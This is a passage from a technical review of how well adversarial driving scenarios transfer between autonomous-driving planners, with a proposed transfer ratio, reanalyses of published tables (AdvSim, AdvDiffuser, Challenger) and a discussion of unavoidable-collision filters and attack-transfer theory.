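SparseDrive improves by 15.8 points when trained on its own scenes and by 12.3 points (78% as much) when trained on DiffusionDrive's. DiffusionDrive improves by 18.3 points on its own scenes and by 6.7 points (37% as much) on SparseDrive's. For both planners, every training run on the planner's own scenes gave a better benchmark score than any run on the other planner's scenes.

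This supports the claim that the scenes are specific to a planner. The types of attack also differed, with mostly cut-ins against DiffusionDrive and a wider mix against SparseDrive, including head-on approaches and braking in front of the ego vehicle. But part of the asymmetry may come from how easily each planner learns. Training on scripted scenes, which target no particular planner, lowered SparseDrive's rate by 10 points and DiffusionDrive's by only 3. A separate experiment used scripted scenes with better escape paths as training labels, computed by the same method as for the searched scenes. DiffusionDrive's rate then fell to 30.8%, the same as with scenes searched against SparseDrive. Those searched scenes therefore helped DiffusionDrive no more than simple scripted ones with equally good labels.

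None of these numbers measures how many failures the two planners share, since a planner can learn from scenes it survived and fail to learn from scenes in which it crashed. The published counts of 32 and 26 cover each planner only on its own scenes. To find the shared failures, a tester would count the untrained DiffusionDrive's collisions on SparseDrive's 50 scenes, then the untrained SparseDrive's collisions on DiffusionDrive's scenes. The videos already exist, so these runs would take very little compute.

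The evidence is also narrow, covering only two planners on one benchmark, and Seyam and colleagues say a third architecture would be needed to confirm the trend. Results vary considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points for DiffusionDrive on its own scenes. The trend does agree in direction with *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, where a generator tuned on one driving policy did not transfer to others.

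An outside tester could not have built this surrogate for a commercial planner because it takes white-box access. The surrogate contains a copy of the planning head, and training the adapter requires the features that pass between perception and planning. Without these, only the second term of the loss remains, which compares trajectories. The tester would have to supply their own planning network and fit it from records, with the problems described above. An outsider can instead build an accurate surrogate of an open planner, search against it, and try the resulting scenes on the commercial stack. Whether this works depends on how often different planners fail in the same scenes.

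## Measuring transfer from one planner to another

To find out how often two planners fail in the same scenes, a tester searches for scenarios against one planner and then runs the other, the target, on them. The target's collision rate is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 20% could mean that the scenarios transferred well, or that the target collides just as often in ordinary scenes. The tester therefore also needs the target's collision rates on the original scenes, before the search changed them, and on scenarios found against the target itself.

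### Running the experiment

A complete experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a source planner, a target planner and a common set of starting scenes.
2. Run the target on the unmodified scenes. The result is its base rate.
3. Search against the target itself and run it on the results, which gives its own-attack rate.
4. Search against the source from the same starting scenes, with the same algorithm, danger score and number of queries as in step 3.
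5. Run the target on every scenario from step 4, including those in which the source didn't crash. The result is the transferred rate.
6. Repeat the runs and, if the search involves chance, the searches too.

The transfer ratio combines the three rates. For a source $A$ and a target $B$ it is

$$r_{A\to B} = \frac{c_B(A) - c_B(\varnothing)}{c_B(B) - c_B(\varnothing)}$$

where $c_B(\varnothing)$ is the base rate, $c_B(B)$ the own-attack rate and $c_B(A)$ the transferred rate. Suppose the target collides in 10% of the unmodified scenes, in 30% of the scenarios found against it and in 20% of the scenarios found against the source. The ratio is 10/20 = 0.5, so the source's scenarios cause half as many additional collisions as a search against the target. At 0 they are no more dangerous to the target than ordinary traffic. The ratio can be negative, because moving a car can also remove a collision.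 It can exceed 1, because a search with few queries rarely finds the worst scenarios for its own planner. This is not a standard measure, but a reader can calculate it from the rates that some papers publish.

The base rate is rarely zero. In a replayed recording, the other cars keep to their recorded paths even if the planner drives more slowly than the human did, so some of them run into the planner's car. The base rate also depends on the test set-up. Before any extra training, SparseDrive's collision rate on the NeuroNCAP benchmark was 28.0% in the tests by Seyam and colleagues but 52.7% over 2,000 runs in *CriticalScenes* (2026), which adapts planners with generated scenes. A ratio of the transferred rate from one of these papers to the base rate from the other would be meaningless.

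If the planner drives on generated camera images, the images themselves may cause collisions, so the unmodified scenes have to go through the same image generator. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) does this for two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD. In closed loop without adversarial cars, both scored above 0.8 on two of the paper's driving measures. They crashed when the adversarial cars were added, so image quality was not the cause.

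Repeated runs are necessary because some planners sample their plans at random and some simulators don't reproduce a run exactly. But four runs of one scene provide less information than one run in each of four scenes. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handle this well in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They run each avoidable scenario four times in closed loop, compare the planner's failures with those on the unedited scene, and calculate the uncertainty with a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws scenes at random with replacement, includes all the runs of each drawn scene, and recalculates the result. The middle 95% of these results is the 95% confidence interval. The same method works for the transfer ratio.

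Estimating the ratio precisely takes more scenes than most experiments use. With the rates in the example above, and assuming they come from independent samples, a 95% interval of ±0.2 takes about 560 scenes and ±0.1 takes about 2,300. Using the same starting scenes for all three rates should reduce these numbers, because a hard scene tends to be hard in every version.

### AdvSim's four planners

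Wang and colleagues published one of the few tables that contain all three rates for several planners. All four planners take lidar data as input:

- IL (imitation learning) predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly.
- NMP, the Neural Motion Planner, predicts a map of how costly it would be to drive to each place.
- PLT is modular, and its planner weighs a set of hand-written safety costs.
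- P3 is the planner from AdvSim's comparison of search algorithms.

Wang and colleagues used AdvSim's Bayesian optimization to search for adversarial scenarios against each planner by changing the path of one vehicle, then ran every planner on all the resulting scenarios. The table gives collision rates within five seconds, with the transfer ratio in brackets.

| Scenarios found against | Tried on IL | Tried on NMP | Tried on PLT | Tried on P3 |
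|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| IL | 25.2% (own) | 17.1% (0.09) | 9.5% (−0.13) | 6.8% (−0.07) |
| NMP | 24.9% (0.94) | 42.2% (own) | 14.5% (0.12) | 14.0% (0.23) |
| PLT | 21.2% (0.17) | 21.5% (0.25) | 31.6% (own) | 13.1% (0.20) |
| P3 | 26.4% (1.25) | 24.2% (0.35) | 22.2% (0.52) | 32.0% (own) |

Raw collision rates can mislead because planners differ in how often they collide in the original scenes. IL collides in 21.2% of PLT's scenarios and NMP in 21.5%, but IL already collides in 20.4% of the original scenes and NMP in 14.5%. PLT's scenarios therefore add 0.8 points for IL and 7.0 points for NMP.

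Ratios with IL as the target, including the high values of 0.94 and 1.25 in the IL column, are unreliable measures of transfer because their denominator is so small. AdvSim's search against IL raised IL's collision rate by only 4.8 points. With 409 test scenes, the 95% interval for that rise is about ±5.7 points if the two rates are treated as independent, so the true rise may be zero.

IL was hard to attack partly because AdvSim's score also rewards departures from the human driver's path. The search against IL increased its distance from that path from 8.74 to 10.77 metres but added few collisions. On the scenarios generated against P3, IL stayed slightly closer to the human path (8.37 metres) than in the original scenes, yet it collided more often than on the scenarios generated against IL itself. If the danger score differs from the reported failure measure, the failure rate on a planner's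 own scenarios is too low and the transfer ratio is too high.

That leaves nine ratios, which run from −0.13 to 0.52 and average 0.17. For these planners, a search against a different planner usually added less than a fifth of the collisions that a search against the target added. P3's scenarios transferred best, with ratios of 0.35 on NMP and 0.52 on PLT. The intervals are wide, about 0.17 to 0.53 for NMP and 0.27 to 0.77 for PLT, so the data don't show that PLT is more vulnerable to P3's scenarios than NMP is. The ratio of 0.12 for NMP's scenarios on PLT is compatible with no transfer. The intervals are approximate because they treat the three rates as independent and some of the published percentages don't correspond to a whole number of scenes out of 409.

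IL's scenarios lowered P3's collision rate from 8.5% to 6.8%, a difference of about seven scenes. The drop could be chance, or it could be a real effect, since AdvSim moves the vehicle nearest to the ego vehicle and some of P3's original collisions may have been with that vehicle. Either way, a paper that reported only the 6.8% would suggest that IL's scenarios broke P3 in about one case in fifteen, when they were no more dangerous to P3 than unedited traffic.

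Transfer also depends on direction. P3's scenarios have a ratio of 0.52 on PLT, while PLT's have 0.20 on P3. Wang and colleagues suggest that P3's scenarios transfer better because P3 is the most robust of the four planners. P3 has the lowest base rate, and its scenarios added 8.6 points on average to the other planners' collision rates. However, PLT has a lower base rate than NMP, yet the scenarios found against each added the same 4.1 points. Four planners are too few to establish that scenarios found against more robust planners transfer better.

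The ratio depends on how well the tester searched against the target. If P3's own-attack rate came from random search (14.7%), the ratio for PLT's scenarios on P3 would be 0.74 instead of 0.20, even though the scenarios and P3's response to them would be the same. Steps 3 and 4 of the experiment therefore use the same algorithm and number of queries.

The table also includes scenarios in which the search failed against the source. P3 collided in about 131 of its own 409 scenarios, but the other planners were tested on all 409. A tester who could run only a few scenarios on the target would probably carry over only the 131, and the target's collision rate would probably be higher. That rate would need its own control, the target's collision rate on the same 131 scenes before the search changed them.

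### What an open-loop result leaves out

AdvSim's tests are open loop, so the planner receives no data on what the adversarial vehicle does during the five-second plan. If the vehicle starts to cut in after two seconds, the planner can avoid a collision only if it predicted the cut-in from the lidar data it received at the start.

Most of the collisions happen late in the plan, when a real vehicle would have had time to react:

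| Own-attack scenarios | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision within 3 seconds | 8.9% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Collision within 5 seconds | 25.2% | 42.2% | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Share of collisions after 3 seconds | 65% | 66% | 83% | 88% |

A vehicle that replanned ten times a second would have made about thirty new plans before the first of these late collisions. Wang and colleagues report transferred rates only for five seconds, so the table can't show whether the early collisions, which are harder to avoid, transfer better or worse.

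Two planners can also crash in the same open-loop scene because their plans pass through the same place. PLT's results on the scenarios AdvSim generated against P3 fit this explanation. Its average distance from the human path hardly changed (5.10 metres in the original scenes and 5.23 in P3's), yet its collision rate rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. PLT probably planned much the same paths as before, and the vehicle AdvSim had moved was now in the way. When AdvSim searched against PLT itself, the distance rose to 7.32 metres, so those scenarios also changed PLT's plans.

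In closed loop, the transferred rate and the own-attack rate would both fall, and their ratio could rise or fall. For fixed scenarios, the ratio would probably fall, because small differences in speed add up with every step, as they probably did for AIM-BEV after its extra training on ordinary traffic.

Open-loop results can't replace the missing closed-loop ones. In *CriticalScenes*, SparseDrive's open-loop path error rose after training on generated scenes, but its closed-loop collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved a great deal in open loop, but its closed-loop collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

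### Weak attacks that seem to transfer

Besides AdvSim's search, Xie and colleagues tried STRIVE's search, a reinforcement-learning adversary (Adv-RL) and their own AdvDiffuser against the rule-based planner and its two surrogates, SimNet and TrafficSim. All the rates in the table are for the rule-based planner, whose base rate in replayed recordings is 8.45%.

| Method | Found against the rule-based planner | Found against SimNet | Found against TrafficSim | Transfer ratios |
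|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 16.20% | 15.96% | 0.77 and 0.74 |
| STRIVE | 10.33% | 9.56% | 10.03% | 0.59 and 0.84 |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 10.74% | 9.62% | 1.09 and 0.55 |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 11.03% | 11.50% | 1.00 and 1.18 |

Xie and colleagues measure transfer by the relative change in the raw collision rate. For AdvSim's search with SimNet as the source, the rate falls from 18.54% to 16.20%, which they report as a 13% drop. For STRIVE it falls from 10.33% to 9.56%, a 7% drop. By this measure STRIVE transfers better than AdvSim.

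But 8.45 points of each rate come from collisions that happen without any attack. STRIVE's search added 1.88 points to this base rate when run against the rule-based planner and 1.11 points when run against SimNet, so it lost 41% of its effect. AdvSim's search lost 23%. The relative change in the raw rate generally makes weak attacks look more transferable. A method that caused no additional collisions would score 8.45% against every source planner and appear to transfer perfectly.

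For STRIVE, even the corrected figure is uncertain. Xie and colleagues don't state the size of their test set, but most of the published rates fit about 426 scenes. At that size, STRIVE's own attack would have caused about eight more collisions than replay, and the attack found against SimNet about five more, so the ratio of 0.59 reflects a difference of about three collisions. The ratios for Adv-RL and AdvDiffuser are uncertain for the same reason, since their own attacks added only about nine and eleven collisions. AdvDiffuser's ratios of 1.00 and 1.18 show that its attacks were about equally mild whichever model it had adapted to, not that it finds dangerous scenarios that transfer.

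Only AdvSim's search gives a usable ratio here. It is higher than any reliable ratio in Wang and colleagues' own table, but its interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.2. Unavoidable collisions may have raised it, since Xie and colleagues describe no check that the scenarios are solvable. The scenarios AdvSim found against the rule-based planner caused nearly identical collision rates in three other models (20.89%, 20.89% and 20.66%), as one would expect if many of the collisions were unavoidable. The rates could also be similar because the three models, all trained to imitate traffic, drive alike.

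The table's highest figure for any planner is 33.33%, for SimNet on scenarios that AdvSim's search found against TrafficSim. It is unclear whether this is good transfer, because Xie and colleagues don't report SimNet's collision rate in replay or on scenarios found against SimNet itself.

### Challenger's scenes, which target no planner

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, take a different approach. They generate dangerous scenes without any planner in the search and then test four end-to-end planners on all of them. Their method works as follows:

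1. It takes a recorded scene from nuScenes and picks one of the other vehicles at random as the adversary.
2. A diffusion model, trained on ordinary driving, proposes a batch of paths for that vehicle. A controller and a bicycle model then turn these into paths the vehicle could physically drive.
3. A score penalizes paths that leave the road or hit anything, including the ego vehicle, and rewards paths that come close to the ego vehicle.
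4. The method keeps mostly high-scoring paths, adds noise to them, uses the diffusion model to make them realistic again, and repeats steps 2 and 3 for several rounds.
5. It discards the scene if the adversary hits anything or if the ego vehicle could no longer drive its recorded path safely.
6. A video generator renders the remaining scenes from six cameras.

Most of the method's effect on the collision rate comes from the proximity score. In a test on 20 starting scenes, UniAD's collision rate was 6.17% with the full method and 0.80% without the score or the repeated rounds.

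The resulting set has 156 scenes, with 6,115 moments at which a planner has to plan. The collision rate is the share of these moments at which the planned path hits something. The table gives the average rate over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Original videos | Original scenes, re-rendered | Challenger scenes | Published increase over the originals | Rate relative to the re-rendered scenes |
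|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12.6 times | 12.3 times as high |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 26.1 times | 19.1 times as high |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% | 8.6 times | 6.6 times as high |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% | 15.9 times | 10.3 times as high |

The published increases of 8.6 to 26.1 times compare the Challenger scenes with real video. The re-rendered scenes are the better control because they went through the same video generator as the Challenger scenes, and using them lowers all four factors. The factors are also unstable because the base rates are small. SparseDrive's base rate of 0.156% corresponds to about nine moments out of 6,019, so a few more or fewer collisions would change its factor noticeably. In percentage points, the increases over the re-rendered scenes range from 0.9 for SparseDrive to 6.7 for VAD.

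These results show that scenes made without a source planner can be dangerous to several planners. They don't give a transfer ratio, because nobody searched against the four planners with the same method, so there is no own-attack rate for comparison.

To study transfer between planners, Xu and colleagues filtered a pool of generated scenes. They kept only the scenes in which one planner failed and then counted how many of those also made each of the other planners fail. A planner fails in a scene if its plan collides at one or more of the scene's moments, of which there are about 39. This is why failure rates per scene are so much higher than the rates per moment above. The rates in the version Xu and colleagues published in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI are as follows:

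| Scenes kept because this planner failed | UniAD also fails | VAD also fails | SparseDrive also fails | DiffusionDrive also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 81.5% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| VAD | 68.8% | – | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| SparseDrive | 44.7% | 59.6% | – | 85.1% |
| DiffusionDrive | 51.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | – |

Xu and colleagues conclude that current end-to-end planners may share weaknesses, and the preprint's abstract claims that behaviours "discovered for one model often transfer to others". But a filter picked out these behaviours after they were generated; the generator did not discover them for any model. Filtering by failure selects scenes that are hard as well as scenes that expose shared weaknesses.

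For example, suppose half the scenes in a pool are easy and half are hard. Two planners each fail in 10% of the easy scenes and 50% of the hard ones, which is 30% of the whole pool, and within each group they fail independently. If a tester keeps only the scenes in which one planner failed, five sixths of the kept scenes are hard, and the other planner fails in 43% of the kept scenes instead of 30%. Selection causes this increase even though the planners have nothing in common except that both fail more often in hard scenes.

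As a control, this experiment needs each planner's failure rate over the whole unfiltered pool, which Xu and colleagues don't report. However, all twelve published percentages fit exactly if UniAD failed in 81 scenes of the pool, VAD in 96, SparseDrive in 94 and DiffusionDrive in 100. For example, 66 scenes in which both UniAD and VAD failed would be 81.5% of 81 and 68.8% of 96. These four totals are the smallest whole numbers that fit, but multiples of them would fit too.

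The table's twelve numbers are then compatible with either strong transfer or almost none, depending on the size of the pool. If the pool was the published set of 156 scenes, the unfiltered failure rates would be between 52% and 64%. SparseDrive would fail in 60% of all scenes but in only 52% of those where UniAD failed, and four of the six pairs of planners would share slightly fewer failures than expected by chance. If the pool had 312 scenes, the unfiltered rates would be between 26% and 32%, and every pair would share 1.7 to 2.7 times as many failures as expected by chance.

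For any pool size, UniAD and VAD share relatively more failures than the other pairs do, and so do SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

The test was also open loop. The video follows the path the human drove, so each plan starts from the human's position, and a bad plan does not change what happens next. Xu and colleagues name this as a main limitation. Seyam and colleagues found that open-loop results on Challenger's scenes did not track the closed-loop safety of SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

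### Closed-loop comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers test several planners in closed loop, but most generate new scenarios for each planner or omit one of the rates needed for the transfer ratio. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) has the largest grid, with six planners, six scenario families and four generation methods in CARLA. Its 144 cells compare how well the methods stage a requested situation and make a planner fail, but none contains scenarios found against one planner and tried on another. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) attacks three planners as black boxes and finds different weaknesses in each, such as trouble at high speed for a partly learned planner. It also adapts the traffic to each planner, so its results measure how general the search method is.

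*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) runs the same scenarios on three planners. It generates collisions with the recorded path of the ego vehicle, so the recording is in effect the source planner. The rule-based planner from STRIVE follows the recorded path with only slight changes in speed, so it tends to reproduce the intended collision. The Intelligent Driver Model also follows that path, but it treats the attacker as a vehicle to follow and brakes early, so it collides less often. The comparison shows that a scenario transfers more easily to a planner that drives like the source, but it doesn't include the success rate of attacks generated against each planner itself.

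Ruan and colleagues' replay of scenarios found against CARLA's autopilot also lacks these rates. The rule-based driver had a 77% collision rate in that replay, but without its collision rate in unmodified left turns, we can't tell whether the scenarios transferred very well or the driver often crashes in left turns anyway.

Papers may also differ in what they mean by open loop. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, the generator computes a fixed adversarial path from a recording of the ego vehicle's drive, and the simulator then reruns the scene with the planner in control. The planner can react to the adversary, but the adversary can't react back. By the usual definition, this is a closed-loop test of the planner with a fixed scenario, and it would suit a transfer experiment well.

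A tester can also transfer a trained adversary instead of finished scenarios. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) fine-tunes scenario generators against particular planners in the MetaDrive simulator, then tests the generators on recorded driving, a car-following rule and a learned planner. The paper argues that an adversary has to keep learning because a planner's weaknesses change as the planner improves.

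*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains an adversary against one planner, then tests it unchanged against others. Its score for attributing responsibility was 87.8% with a simpler version of the original planner and 86.0% with a planner of a different design. In both cases, fewer than 0.1% of the scenarios were infeasible. This is good evidence that a reactive adversary keeps working after the planner changes. However, the score concerns who is responsible for a conflict, not how often the planner crashes, and the paper does not compare the adversary with one trained against the new planner.

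A complete closed-loop table for two open planners would not take much computing. KING's search took three minutes per scene on a consumer graphics card, so 560 scenes would take about 28 hours with AIM-BEV as the source, and somewhat longer with TransFuser because CARLA has to render its images. Running the unmodified scenes and the exchanged scenarios once each per repetition would add little to that time.

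## Why some scenarios transfer and others do not

A scenario in which no driver could have avoided the collision will transfer to every planner, so a tester has to remove such scenarios before testing any other explanation of transfer.

### Collisions that nobody could avoid

Take a cut-in on a motorway. The ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s, and a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s moves into its lane at a distance $g$ ahead. The closing speed $\Delta v$ is 10 m/s. If the planner takes $\rho$ seconds to react and then brakes at $a$, it avoids the collision only if

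$$g > \Delta v\,\rho + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2a}$$

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 5 metres during the reaction and another 7.7 metres during braking, so the ego vehicle needs a gap of at least 12.7 metres to avoid a crash. At a gap of 12 metres it hits the other car at 3 m/s, and at 10 metres it hits at 5.9 m/s. Below 5 metres it hits the other car before it starts braking. The table gives the smallest gap that avoids a crash at three closing speeds.

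| Ego vehicle's response | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 8 m/s² | 4.1 m | 11.3 m | 21.6 m |
| Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 6.5 m/s² | 4.4 m | 12.7 m | 24.8 m |
| Reacts in 1 s, brakes at 6.5 m/s² | 6.9 m | 17.7 m | 32.3 m |
| Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 3 m/s² | 6.7 m | 21.7 m | 45.0 m |
| Reacts in 0.5 s, moves 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² | 7.0 m | 13.9 m | 20.9 m |

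Above a closing speed of about 12 m/s, swerving needs less room than braking at 6.5 m/s². A filter that considers only braking therefore discards fast cut-ins where a planner could avoid a crash by swerving into the next lane if it is free.

The choice of filter can greatly change the measured transfer. Suppose two planners both brake at 6.5 m/s², but one reacts in half a second and the other in a full second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the quick planner crashes at gaps below 12.7 metres and the slow one at gaps below 17.7. If a search against the slow planner returns crashes spread evenly over gaps from 5 to 17.7 metres, the quick planner crashes in 61% of them. A filter that discards crashes unavoidable with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s² removes gaps below 8.3 metres, which lowers the figure to 47%. A filter set to the quick planner's own reaction time and braking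 removes all gaps below 12.7 metres, which lowers it to zero.

Differences in filtering may partly explain why scenarios from AdvSim's search transferred much better in Xie and colleagues' tests than in Wang and colleagues', although the planners also differed.

Published filters differ considerably in which collisions they count as avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds before it, the ego vehicle had 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than $v^2/(2a) + 1.5$ metres, where $v$ is the ego vehicle's own speed and $a$ is 6.5 m/s². At 25 m/s, that distance is 49.6 metres. The formula treats the car ahead as stationary. If a car cuts in 30 metres ahead and the planner never brakes, the gap two seconds before the crash is 20 metres. The braking condition fails, even though 12.7 metres would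 have been enough.

The two-second window also produces the opposite error. If a car cuts in 6 metres ahead and the crash follows 0.6 seconds later, the collision counts as avoidable because the lane was still clear two seconds before the crash. *Teach-to-Crash* calls its measure weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault.

*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) samples 700,000 four-second trajectories from the nuPlan recordings and discards a scenario if every trajectory in the resulting set collides. A trajectory that avoids the collision may start braking before the other car has moved, so the filter can keep scenarios that a planner could survive only by knowing the future. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a collision as avoidable if both camera and lidar detected the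 other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames. The car that cuts in 6 metres ahead would easily pass this check if it had been driving in plain view in the next lane. Before the search begins, Rempe and colleagues drop starting scenes in which the ego vehicle never exceeds 1 m/s, because a stationary car can't get out of the way.

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires the system to avoid a slower car that cuts in if the car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a reference point and the gap satisfies a time-to-collision formula. The visibility condition allows for a driver starting to react before the other car crosses the line. A filter for transfer experiments should do the same by starting the reaction time when the movement becomes recognizable.

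### Shared training and shared design

Planners that learned from the same data or have the same structure might fail in the same scenarios. The clearest evidence comes from hand-written code, where Apollo and Autoware both have oversized safety margins.

The evidence for learned planners is weaker. AIM-BEV and TransFuser, which imitated the same expert, tended to crash in the same ways, but Hanselmann and colleagues did not test either planner on scenarios generated against the other. The pairs of planners that shared the most failures in Challenger's scenes may have similar designs, but Xu and colleagues did not vary design or training data separately.

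Similarity between planners does not guarantee that scenarios transfer. AIM-BEV's collision rate on its own scenarios dropped to 57% after a little extra training, which changed the network's weights only slightly. Seyam and colleagues found different dominant attack types for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, even though the two shared many failures in Challenger's scenes. Shared training data and architecture probably help scenarios transfer, but how much each contributes is conjecture.

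### Arriving at the right moment

A search places the adversary where the ego vehicle would be under the source planner. If the target planner drives a little slower, a replayed adversary may cross the junction before the ego vehicle arrives.

The tolerance can be calculated for two cars that cross at right angles. If each is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, each travels 6.3 metres between entering and fully leaving the shared area, which takes 0.63 seconds at 10 m/s. If the source planner and the adversary reach the area at the same moment, a target planner that drives 5% slower than the source arrives 0.63 seconds late after about 12 seconds of driving, when the adversary has already left. A planner that drives 10% slower falls that far behind in less than 6 seconds. Cars in KING's scenes drive at around 4 m/s, so the adversary occupies the area for longer, 1.6 seconds. Over a 20-second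 scene, a speed difference of about 8% is still enough for the cars to miss each other.

Some scenarios are far less sensitive to timing. A car that stops in the ego vehicle's lane and stays there endangers any planner that uses the lane, no matter when the planner arrives. Blocked lanes and slow cars ahead should therefore transfer better than crossing conflicts. The transfer tables for AdvSim and AdvDiffuser don't separate collisions by type, so this is still a prediction.

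The best-supported explanation is that fixed scenarios fail when the target planner drives differently from the drive they were built on. AIM-BEV's drop to 57% supports this, as does a comparison in *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, where the planner that stayed closest to the recorded drive reproduced the intended collisions most often. But a low transferred rate does not separate cases where the target recognized the danger and avoided it from cases where it never met the adversary.

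A procedure from *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* would help to distinguish scenarios in which the ego vehicle slows down in response to traffic from those in which it does not. It removes the other road users, runs the scenario ten times to find the path the ego vehicle takes without them, and then puts them back. If the ego vehicle now spends at least five more frames near some point on that path than near the previous point, it slowed down in response to traffic.

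In a transfer experiment, the tester would run the source and target planners on the empty road. If the target arrives later than the source, the tester can delay the adversary by the same amount and rerun the scenario. A crash after this correction shows that the planners share the failure and that only the timing differed.

### Whether a stronger source planner helps

The cut-in example also shows why scenarios found against a more robust planner might transfer better, as Wang and colleagues suggest for P3. The slow planner crashes at every gap where the quick one does, so every scenario found against the quick planner transfers to the slow one. Only 61% of scenarios transfer in the other direction.

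The argument holds only if one planner is better in every respect. If one brakes early but never leaves its lane, while the other reacts late but swerves readily, each will survive some scenarios that defeat the other. A strong planner's failures also lie closer to the physical limit, so a solvability filter removes more of them.

The hypothesis remains a conjecture. AdvSim's four planners are too few to establish it, and Seyam and colleagues' training results suggest the opposite. DiffusionDrive collided more often than SparseDrive before training, so the hypothesis would predict that its scenes help SparseDrive less than SparseDrive's scenes help DiffusionDrive, but they helped more. These results are only indirect evidence, because they measure the benefit of training on another planner's scenes rather than whether crashes transfer.

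### The theory of attack transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, developed a general account for classifiers. A classifier has a loss $\ell$, which is high when it gets an input wrong. An attacker without access to this classifier uses a surrogate with loss $\hat\ell$ and changes the input, by at most a length $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises $\hat\ell$ fastest. If the change is small enough for the losses to be roughly linear, the target's loss rises by

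$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With access to the target itself, $\cos\theta$ would be 1. The theory therefore has two main quantities, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, $\cos\theta$. Alignment is the share of the target's own-attack effect that survives the transfer, which makes it the equivalent of the transfer ratio for very small attacks. Demontis and colleagues add the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at the attack point changes when someone retrains the surrogate on new data of the same kind. High variability means that the attack may exploit an accident of one training run.

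They tested this by classifying handwritten eights and nines. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images, with a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier, and repeated the experiment ten times. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. Simple surrogates gave better attacks on average than complex ones, even when trained on a fifth of the data. A second experiment, on malware detection, confirmed the main findings.

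The theory applies to traffic if the input becomes the adversary's controls $u$ and the loss becomes the danger score $J(u;\pi)$. Alignment is then the similarity between two planners' gradients of $J$ with respect to $u$. The direct part of KING's gradient depends on the planner only through the path that the ego vehicle drives, so two planners that drive the same path have the same direct gradient, even if their networks are completely different. For AIM-BEV, the direct part accounted for nearly all of the attack's success.

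Suppose the adversary is 10 metres to the side of the source's ego vehicle, and the target's ego vehicle is 5 metres further back. The directions from the adversary to the two vehicles differ by 27 degrees, and the cosine of that angle is 0.89. When the adversary is 2 metres from the source's ego vehicle, the angle is 68 degrees and the cosine is 0.37. Early search steps therefore make the scene more dangerous for both planners, while steps that close the last few metres mainly make it more dangerous for the source. A tester could check this by stopping a search at different stages and running the unfinished scenarios on the target.

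The size of the target's gradient corresponds to how quickly the danger to a planner rises as the adversary moves. Demontis and colleagues warn that it can't rank models trained with different learning algorithms, which makes it harder to use. It is zero or undefined for a rule-based planner, but the lack of a gradient gives no protection. Random forests, which classify using yes-or-no thresholds, also have no gradient. In the digit experiment, attacks prepared on most other classifiers still fooled them with small changes. One tree checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised it from 0 to 0.028. Apollo's check for a free width of 2.11 metres is a similar threshold.

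A tester could measure variability by retraining the source planner several times and replaying its scenarios on each version. AIM-BEV's 57% is one such measurement. The result on simple surrogates also suggests searching for scenarios against a plain car-following rule instead of a detailed network. However, that result comes from classifiers, and Xie and colleagues' experiment with stand-ins doesn't test the idea.

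The theory fits traffic badly in two respects. It assumes small changes, while a scenario search may move a car by many metres and change how the ego vehicle drives. It also has no equivalent of solvability, the requirement that the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. Attacks on classifiers transfer better if they push the loss as high as the limit on the change allows, instead of stopping at the first mistake. KING stops at the first collision. A search that continued would find crashes with more overlap, which would survive small differences in timing. But it would also close off the ego vehicle's escape routes, so the attacks that transfer best in traffic are ones that no planner could avoid.

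### Altered images

Altering a camera image corrupts what a planner's network extracts from it without changing the traffic. Two recent studies of such attacks found very different rates of transfer.

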